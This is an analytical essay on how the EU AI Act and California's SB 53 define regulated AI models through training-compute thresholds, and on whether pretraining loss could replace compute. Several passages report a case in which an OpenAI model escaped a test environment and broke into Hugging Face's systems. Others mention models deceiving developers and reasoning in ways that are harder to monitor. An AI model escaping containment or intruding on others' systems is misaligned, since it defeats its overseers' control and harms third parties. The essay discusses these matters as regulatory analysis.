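Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for several possible futures and to reconsider their plans when specific events occur. Their examples include AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks and AI automating more than half of AI research. An agency could use either event as a trigger without defining AGI, but it would still have to specify how much human help a system may receive and how to measure the share of research that AI has automated.

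## General-purpose and systemic-risk models in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates highly capable AI without using the term AGI. It defines "general-purpose AI models", which can perform many different tasks, and a subset of the most advanced ones, called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for both through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their global annual turnover, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

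The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the different purposes of the two classes. Many businesses build products on general-purpose models and need to understand them, so a provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must supply documentation. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, because that data often includes protected works. The target class for these duties is roughly the models that many other products depend on. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The target class for these additional duties is the models that could do large-scale damage, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights.

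The Act and the guidelines define each class once in words and once with a number.

| Class | Source | Test | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | Article 3(63) | "significant generality" and competence at many distinct tasks | binding |
| General-purpose | 2025 guidelines | more than 10²³ FLOP, and produces language, or images or video from text | indicative |
| Systemic risk | Articles 3(64) and 51(1) | capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models | binding |
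| Systemic risk | Article 51(2) | more than 10²⁵ FLOP | presumption that the provider can contest |

The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Significant generality

Article 3(63) covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be integrated into a variety of other systems. It leaves out models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

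This definition is much easier to meet than most definitions of AGI. "Competently" implies no comparison with educated adults or practised specialists, and the chatbots of 2023 could already draft letters, translate and summarise reports, so there is little risk that the definition covers nothing. The lower boundary is hard to draw because nobody can say how many tasks make a "wide range" or when two tasks are "distinct". The European Commission accepts that it cannot list the tasks a model must be able to perform.

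The Act's recitals are introductory passages that guide its interpretation. Recital 98 suggests a rough threshold: models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The Commission combined parameter count and amount of data into a single measure, training compute.

### How to estimate training compute

In the usual formula for a language model (six times parameters times training tokens), the six arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and in about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, tried the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. With about 15.6 trillion tokens, it gives

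6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A more detailed calculation, which allowed for the extra work of processing long texts, gave 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. Both figures are well above 10²⁵.

A provider can instead estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. The guidelines give the example of an image generator that used 200,000 chip-hours. At 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and 50% utilisation, that is 200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5, or about 10²³ FLOP.

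Erben and colleagues give four reasons for regulating by compute. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Developers can estimate how much they will use before training begins. Outsiders such as cloud providers could check the amount without seeing the developer's secrets. And since compute is expensive, a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. The European Commission still calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and may use benchmarks in future.

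Whether a model reaches the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold also depends on which calculations count. The European Commission counts fine-tuning and the generation of private training data, including data that the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. Evaluations and failed experiments do not count. Neither does the training of a "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. If a company trains a parent with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then uses a total of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate the parent's outputs and train a smaller model on them, the smaller model falls below the threshold even though it may inherit much of the parent's ability.

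Providers' compute estimates may also be off by 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold. An error of that size hardly matters for identifying dangerous models, since nothing suggests that danger begins at exactly 10²⁵, but it makes the boundary less sharp than it appears.

### The 10²³ test

The European Commission proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP for general-purpose models in its April 2025 consultation draft and raised it to 10²³ in the final version. Several of the draft's reference models fell below 10²³, but academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research, and the Commission decided that such models were unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. Comparing a definition with its target class is a good way to correct it. However, the new threshold excludes research models by their training compute,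 so it also excludes commercial models trained with the same amount.

The higher threshold, 10²³ FLOP, matches the recital only loosely. One of the guidelines' reference models has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which seems to meet the recital's description of "at least a billion" parameters and "a large amount of data", but its training used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

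When the guidelines came out, The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be. A class that large is tolerable if the duties are mostly paperwork, but it would be hard to evaluate so many models for catastrophic risks.

Compute alone would be a badly over-inclusive criterion, because developers can use as much of it on a narrow task as on a broad one. The guidelines therefore also require that a model can generate language (as text or audio), or images or video from text. The European Commission argues that people use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, so a model that generates it can usually do more kinds of task than one that doesn't. The guidelines then apply both conditions to hypothetical models, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold.

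| Purpose of the model | Meets the numerical test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | yes, it generates text | no |
| Reading text aloud | yes, it generates speech | no |
| Increasing the resolution of images | yes, according to the Commission | no |
| Making music from text prompts | yes, it sings lyrics | no |
| Playing chess or video games | no | no |
| Modelling the weather | no | no |

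The condition about output removes the chess and weather models. The other four pass the numerical test, and the Commission removes them by returning to Article 3(63), on the grounds that each can do only a narrow set of tasks. (The image enhancer arguably shouldn't have passed. The test refers to text-to-image models, and this one starts from an image.)

An exception also works in the other direction, so that a model below 10²³ FLOP is general-purpose if it does display significant generality. Let N be the models that pass the numerical test and G those that fit the words of Article 3(63). The first exception removes N ∖ G and the second adds G ∖ N, which leaves

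(N ∩ G) ∪ (G ∖ N) = G.

The compute threshold therefore creates a presumption but does not determine which models belong to the class. A small company with a 10²¹ FLOP model can assume it is outside the class without hiring a lawyer to interpret "generality". Larger developers have less certainty. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns that the Commission may depart from the threshold depending on the range of tasks a model can perform.

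The music model is the most doubtful exclusion. The Commission treats text-to-image models as general because they can produce a wide range of visual outputs, but a music model can produce a requiem, a jazz solo and an advertising jingle. If a portrait and a company logo are distinct tasks, it is hard to see why these three pieces of music are not. The Act also imposes copyright duties because developers train on protected works, and a music generator raises that problem at least as much as a chatbot does. Ordinary copyright law still applies to its developer, but the developer doesn't have to publish a summary of the training data. The definition is therefore under-inclusive for the purpose of protecting copyright, although excluding the model makes sense if the aim is to identify general ability.

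### Models that stay inside the company

The Act's exception for pre-release research may exclude some of the models that most worry regulators. In August 2026 OpenAI published its report on a model that had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis of the EU's first requests for information, notes that the incident happened during internal testing. Article 3(63) excludes models in development, and the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market" both depend on supplying the model to others. A model could therefore cause the damage the Act is meant to prevent before it legally counts as a general-purpose model.

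Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that models they keep in-house fall outside the Act's scope. The European Commission's reading partly supports this. In its questions and answers on the guidelines, the Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that writes much of a company's commercial software might qualify, as might a parent model kept in-house to produce training data for a smaller one that the company sells.

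The European Commission also counts a model's life from the start of its main training run, and expects providers to notify it before that run begins if they can foresee crossing 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that plans to sell a model therefore has duties while still training it. The exception is most damaging when a developer uses a model only in experiments and never intends to release it. Leaving out such a model suits the purpose of the general-purpose class, since there are no customers who need documentation, but not the purpose of the systemic-risk class, since the model could still break into another company's computers. The same definition has to serve both purposes because only general-purpose models can be in the systemic-risk class.

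### Matching the most advanced models

The Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This definition compares models with each other, whereas other definitions name a level of ability, such as that of an educated adult. The European Commission confirms that it does not consider this standard fixed and expects it to rise.

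A relative class always has members, because some model is the most advanced even in a year when no model is dangerous. This definition could therefore never have been "empty so far". Let c(m) be the ability of a model m, F the lowest ability that still counts as among the most advanced, and h the ability at which large-scale harm becomes possible. The definition covers models with c(m) ≥ F, while the target class is those with c(m) ≥ h. If F is below h, the definition includes models that are not capable of large-scale harm. Once F rises above h, it leaves out every model with h ≤ c(m) < F. A model that was once at the frontier can leave the class with its abilities unchanged, only because other companies have built better ones.

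The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. By that definition, a model that has fallen behind the most advanced ones no longer poses systemic risk, whatever harm it can do. This makes the problem hard to see, because critics who use the Act's terms can't say that such a model still poses systemic risk.

A reasonable defence of the relative standard is that h may rise too. Erben and colleagues argue that a once-risky model may stop being risky as society adapts and newer AI helps to defend against it. This is plausible for hacking, since defenders can use a better model to find and repair the flaws that an older one would exploit. It is less plausible for biological weapons, because a better model cannot itself vaccinate people. The relative standard is sound only if defences improve about as fast as frontier models do, and Article 3(64)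 contains no test of whether this is happening.

In practice, a model does not automatically leave the systemic-risk class when it falls behind the frontier. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and this threshold has not changed while developers have used more and more compute. The number of models above the threshold therefore keeps growing, even though the Act's verbal definition covers only a small group at the frontier. A model that is above the threshold but well behind the frontier does not meet the verbal definition, and the Act has a procedure for removing it from the class.

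### Rebuttal, designation and revision

The drafters expected the 10²⁵ FLOP training-compute threshold to misclassify some models and provided three ways to correct this. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the presumption that it poses systemic risk, which addresses over-inclusion. The Commission can address under-inclusion by designating models below the threshold, and it can also change the threshold itself.

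A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, it may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Evidence of good safeguards won't help, because the Commission regards a model that needs safeguards as one that still poses the risk. This is sensible, since safeguards can fail. The obvious argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, with its benchmark scores as evidence. That argument might succeed for a model trained in 2027 with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even if the model could do everything the leading models of 2025 could.

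The European Commission may also designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It uses the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, compute, types of input and output, benchmark results and number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for AI agents. From six months after designation, the provider may ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

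Over-inclusion is easier to correct than under-inclusion. A provider that wants its model removed from the systemic-risk class knows the model and has a strong incentive to apply. The Commission has to discover for itself that a model below the thresholds poses a systemic risk, because providers currently have to notify it only about models that meet them. The distilled model in the earlier example would reach the market without any notification.

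The rules can also miss changes that other companies make to a model. According to the European Commission, a business that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 10²⁵ FLOP of further training. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes only a tiny fraction of that.

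There is little evidence that anyone has used the first two corrections. The European Commission does not appear to have published a decision on any rebuttal. Unofficial reports in May 2026 described designations of particular models, but official sources do not confirm them. The Commission's account of the year before its enforcement powers began describes notifications and technical discussions with providers but mentions no designation. Enforcement has so far taken other forms. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, and Huxiu reports that more than 30 providers received one.

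The third correction is to amend the threshold by a delegated act, a legal instrument that the Commission can adopt without new legislation. *Article 51* requires the Commission to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, but it had not done so by the summer of 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act that July to simplify its implementation, but did not change that article. The Commission's online text, which is consolidated to 27 July 2026 and marks every passage the omnibus altered, still gives the threshold as 10²⁵.

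### How many models are above 10²⁵

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not seem to have published one, so official sources do not show how many models now exceed 10²⁵ FLOP.

Outside estimates vary widely. Erben and colleagues forecast the total for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months.

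Counting the models above the Act's compute threshold is difficult partly because many developers no longer disclose their training compute. Epoch AI looks for models that score at least as well as weaker models known to exceed the threshold, then estimates their compute, in some cases from the scores. The Act uses compute to predict capability. Epoch's method does the reverse, so it will tend to overestimate the compute of models that were trained unusually efficiently. A list based on providers' own notifications would not have this problem.

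### Whether to raise the threshold

The dispute over the threshold began before the Commission could enforce it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed to raise it to reduce the burden on their companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the question separate from the wider simplification of EU digital rules, which is consistent with the omnibus leaving Article 51 unchanged. By April 2026, the Commission had not committed to a change.

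Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10²⁶ because they think 10²⁵ covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They want the regulator to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. Staff numbers lend this some support. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports just over 40 people in the office's AI safety unit. If Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2028 is right and the unit doesn't grow, each person would oversee between about three and eight models. But providers do most of the evaluating, and the office can choose which of their reports to examine closely, so a long list is a serious problem only if the office gives every model the same attention.

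The main argument against raising the threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, which on its own would call for lowering it. Compute has also become a worse guide to ability. Erben and colleagues note that developers now improve models through further training after the main run, and by letting them reason for longer when they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of its R1 model's training compute for this further training. A company could keep improving one base model in these ways while adding little to its total training compute. Raising the threshold would then exempt models that are becoming more capable.

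Each side has a different class of models in mind. A threshold meant to track the most advanced models and learn what is coming has to rise with the largest training runs, while one meant to cover every model above some dangerous level of ability has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Erben and colleagues ask the Commission which purpose the threshold should serve, and say that science alone can't settle the question. The text of the Act mostly favours the first purpose, since Article 51 requires a threshold that reflects the state of the art. The European Commission also describes its task as continuing to "single out the most advanced models". But the duties attached to the class, such as reporting serious incidents, are meant to prevent harm, which fits the second purpose better.

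There is a good case for leaving the threshold too low rather than too high, because that error is easier to correct. A wrongly included provider can apply to be excluded. If the threshold is too high, the Commission has to find the missing models without notifications, relying on a power it has apparently never used. A low threshold does burden companies whose harmless models exceed it. The Commission could reduce that burden by publishing a few rebuttal decisions, so that other providers could predict how it would decide.

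A single increase in the threshold would soon be outdated. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four to five times a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the largest runs grow tenfold in about a year and a half. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶ today, in a year and a half it would be as far behind the largest runs as 10²⁵ is now. They also consider a threshold that moves automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run. But then a company could enter or leave the class because of a competitor's announcement, and the leading laboratories could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous review by a permanent body of experts.

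Other researchers would rely less on compute. A Joint Research Centre study, summarised in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, proposes using a model's number of users as an indicator. Used alone, this indicator would cover a mediocre chatbot with 50 million users, which could influence society through its popularity, but miss a powerful hacking model with 50 users. It makes more sense as an addition to the compute test than as a replacement.

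Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, go further and argue that general-purpose models are a poor target for regulation. The same model can screen job applicants, write children's stories and draft contracts, and the risks of these uses have little in common. A single rule for all of them has to rely on technical features such as compute, which are easy to measure but often poor proxies for the harms. The paper recommends regulating uses and impacts instead. This is persuasive for hiring or lending, where the harm depends on what the employer or bank does with the model. The intrusion at Hugging Face is harder to address this way, because it happened during a test, before anyone had put the model to commercial use.

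## California's computing threshold for frontier models

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, also classifies general-purpose models by training compute. Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. The EU's threshold creates a presumption that a provider can contest and the Commission can override, while California's alone determines whether a general-purpose model is a "frontier model". In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier.

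The legislature stated in the law itself which models it meant to cover, which makes the definition unusually easy to test. According to the opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it aimed to alert the public to risks from "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also required a yearly check that the term "frontier model" still applies to models at the frontier. In the findings, the legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too, but left those models to later legislation. By the law's own standard, the definition is therefore under-inclusive only if it misses a model at the frontier.

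### The nested definitions

| Term | Meaning in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Foundation model | an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks |
| Frontier model | a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Frontier developer | anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and has used or intends to use that much compute |
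| Large frontier developer | a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| Catastrophic risk | a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |

These definitions avoid circularity because a number, not the developer, determines what counts as a frontier model.

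A risk counts as catastrophic only if the harm also comes about in one of the listed ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Because the definition covers only frontier models, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations could help someone kill a thousand people without posing a "catastrophic risk" in this sense. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk similarly excludes harm from models that have fallen behind the most advanced ones.

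Chatbots easily meet the three conditions for a foundation model, but specialised models may not. A model trained only on DNA and protein sequences has neither a broad data set nor general output, so no amount of compute would make it a frontier model, even if it could help to design a pathogen. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but SB 53 has no equivalent.

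SB 53 counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. This partly answers the objection in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) that lawmakers were assuming that capability comes from ever larger pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were by then turning to models that reason at length before they answer. The law counts the training that teaches a model to reason, but not the computing the model uses when it reasons about a problem. A model given an hour to reason instead of a minute may solve much harder problems with its training compute unchanged.

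The wording also leaves a gap when two companies train the same model. Suppose one company releases a model that it trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and another uses a further 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train it with reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ makes the result a frontier model. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to reach the threshold, and neither company has. On that reading, the model is covered but nobody has any duties regarding it. A court might instead treat the second company as having used the first one's compute.

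The threshold also counts every operation the same, whether it uses 16-bit numbers or less precise 8-bit ones. Chips usually do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast, and Nvidia's Rubin chips do it 4.4 times as fast, as Vladimir Nesov notes in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Two companies could therefore run identical chips for the same three months and end up on opposite sides of the threshold because one used 8-bit numbers and the other used 16-bit.

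### Where 10²⁶ came from

Biden's order, issued in October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but California's legislators had already borrowed the number. In 2024, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have regulated models that passed 10²⁶ and cost more than $100 million to train, according to the analysis of the later bill in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). (The committee describes the threshold as 10²⁶ operations "per second". A million leading chips together manage a few times 10²¹ per second, so a law with that wording would have covered nothing at all.)

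Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting in his veto message that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations, and Newsom signed that bill, which kept the 10²⁶ threshold.

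The drafters narrowed SB 53 several times to satisfy its opponents. They excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, which an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had justified as protection for start-ups, to $500 million. They replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer with annual recommendations from the state's Department of Technology. They also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk.

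If the law had its own definition of dangerous capabilities, it could have tied duties to what a model can do. After the merger, a model's capabilities matter only if its compute already brings it under the law. Large frontier developers must still describe capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, but those frameworks need to cover only frontier models.

The committee did give a reason for relying on compute. It thought that progress in AI came mostly from scaling up training, so that the frontier models at any time would generally be the ones that took the most compute. Its four examples of frontier models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek has published enough about R1's base model to check the last one. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

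6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

R1's total training compute, including reinforcement learning, is about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, one twenty-fifth of the threshold. So at least one of the committee's examples of a frontier model did not meet the definition in the bill it was analysing.

### Duties that depend on the model and on the company

| Duty | Who has it | Models it concerns |
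|---|---|---|
| Publish a short transparency report on release | frontier developers | frontier models |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days | frontier developers | frontier models |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | large frontier developers | frontier models |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months | large frontier developers | frontier models |
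| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | frontier developers | all foundation models |

A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, one model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and nothing in the definition ends that status. But most of its duties apply only to its models above the threshold. If it later builds a better model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, it doesn't have to issue a transparency report on that model or cover it in its safety framework. The law encourages but doesn't require it to report incidents involving that model.

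The whistleblower provisions are broader because their definition of catastrophic risk uses "foundation model" instead of "frontier model". An employee responsible for safety at the same company could therefore warn the Attorney General about the smaller model and be protected. An employee in the same role at a company that had never started a training run above 10²⁶ operations would have no protection under SB 53, even if that company's model were the most capable in the world.

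Compute isn't the only limit on what companies must report. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, and that Wiener called this a mistake. The law's definition of a critical safety incident suggests why. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which has thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. The only other incidents that count are theft of a model's weights that injures someone, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A model with ten times the threshold compute could therefore break into another company's computers without causing a reportable incident. Some kinds of incident originally counted even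 if they did no harm, and the committee lists this change among the concessions to opponents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law after the break-in.

SB 53 covers models that a company keeps to itself better than the AI Act does. A large frontier developer has to assess the catastrophic risks of using its frontier models internally, even if it never sells them. But this duty also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

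### How many models the threshold covers

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had probably passed the threshold before Newsom signed the law. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train it, about five times the threshold. Meta had already come within a factor of 2.5 in 2024, when it used about 4 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1. Brookings' explainer *What is California's AI safety law?* nevertheless states that no current model met the threshold, which it puts "several orders of magnitude" above the training runs of the time. If that were correct, the definition would not yet have covered any model, which is no fault in a law meant for future systems.

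Brookings also counts five to eight companies as covered, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and treats the revenue test as a separate way to be covered. The test is an additional condition, because a large frontier developer must first be a frontier developer. If no model had met the threshold, the law could have covered a company only if it had started training one that would.

Anthropic's disclosure on 4 December 2026 gave much better evidence about its own models. It came with an essay by the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The Chinese technology publication 机器之心 gives the most detailed account of the figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("In a rare move, Anthropic publishes its loss curves"). It quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that people often overestimate the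 compute behind Claude, and that many of the year's models used far less than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which he says have contributed more to recent gains in capability than larger training runs. He expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ in a single run.

According to backslashN, the figure is comparable with California's because it includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. Anthropic did not say which models fell below the threshold. Nesov points out that "most" allows for the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, to have used more, and guesses that several of the Opus models used less. The statement also does not cover the three unreleased models that Anthropic described the same day. Anthropic has wanted a lower threshold since June 2026, so the disclosure supports its position, but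 the company would also be among those with more duties under a lower threshold.

Even with these gaps, the disclosure shows that the definition is under-inclusive by the legislature's own standard. Some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 don't meet SB 53's definition of a "frontier model". Anthropic may well describe their risks publicly anyway, but SB 53 doesn't require it to, and the Attorney General couldn't fine it for omissions.

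The disclosure also weakens the argument, made in the European debate, that a threshold meant to track the most advanced models has to rise with the largest training runs. If the most advanced models do not come from the largest runs, a rising threshold will miss more of them. A lower threshold would track the frontier better and catch more models with dangerous abilities, though it would also cover many more harmless models.

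Outsiders had not known how much compute the leading models used. Four days before the disclosure, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs as about a hundredth of what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That implies about 10²⁷ FLOPs for a leading model, at least ten times what most of the year's Claude models used. SB 53 does little to prevent such mistakes, because the transparency report has to give a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. If a company publishes no report, a reader can't tell whether it has broken the law or trained a model the law doesn't cover.

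### The effect of better algorithms

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In other words, reaching a given level of ability takes about a sixth as much compute as it did a year earlier. If an ability costs 10²⁶ operations now and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it costs

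C(t) = 10²⁶ ÷ gᵗ.

The estimate of g is uncertain, so it is worth trying slower and faster rates too.

| Yearly gain | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until it costs 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1 year |

At the sixfold rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations to reach when Biden signed his order in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ in December 2026. This estimate applies one average rate to all three years and to very different abilities, so the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. Even if the rate were threefold a year, the figure would be about 3 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold.

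The export controls of the 1990s became less effective because chips got faster, but officials knew how much faster. Algorithmic progress is harder to follow because companies keep their best methods secret. A regulator may learn that a threshold has stopped working only from a disclosure like Anthropic's. A company that wants to avoid the law can also use its efficiency gains to stay just below 10²⁶ instead of building a larger model. Brookings reports that critics worried about this incentive, which becomes easier to act on as algorithms improve.

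Efficiency gains can also make a fixed threshold over-inclusive. A company with inefficient training methods might use 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that is years behind the frontier. It would have to publish a transparency report on that model, while a rival that trained a better model with half the compute would not.

### Pretraining loss as a replacement

Two weeks before Kaplan's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a different measure. Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining. For a text of N tokens,

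L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | the tokens before it),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token that the model thought 90% likely adds 0.11 to the sum, and one it thought 50% likely adds 0.69. Lower loss therefore means better prediction. (Perplexity, another common measure, is e raised to the power L.)

Pachocki suggested that companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. According to 机器之心's summary, he favours loss because it puts broad ability into a single number, doesn't reach a ceiling as benchmarks do, and can give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage at which he thinks new risks may appear. OpenAI has another reason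 to watch loss, because it found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

Unlike compute, loss reflects better algorithms. If a company finds a way to train a model to make the same predictions with a sixth of the operations, the model's training compute falls but its loss stays the same. Better algorithms therefore wouldn't weaken a threshold based on loss the way they have weakened the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

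Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, but objects to using it alone as a limit, because it doesn't measure anything a model learns afterwards. The scores below are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
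| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnet models have nearly the same loss, but the last scores 10.5 points higher than the first. A law covering every model with a loss below 0.89 would have included OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but not o3, which is more capable. No loss cutoff could have covered o3 without also covering GPT-4.5.

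The two companies' losses can't be compared, because a loss depends on the text it is measured on. OpenAI measured at least some of its losses on its own internal code. A statute would have to name a standard text and keep it out of every company's training data, since a model trained on a text predicts it better.

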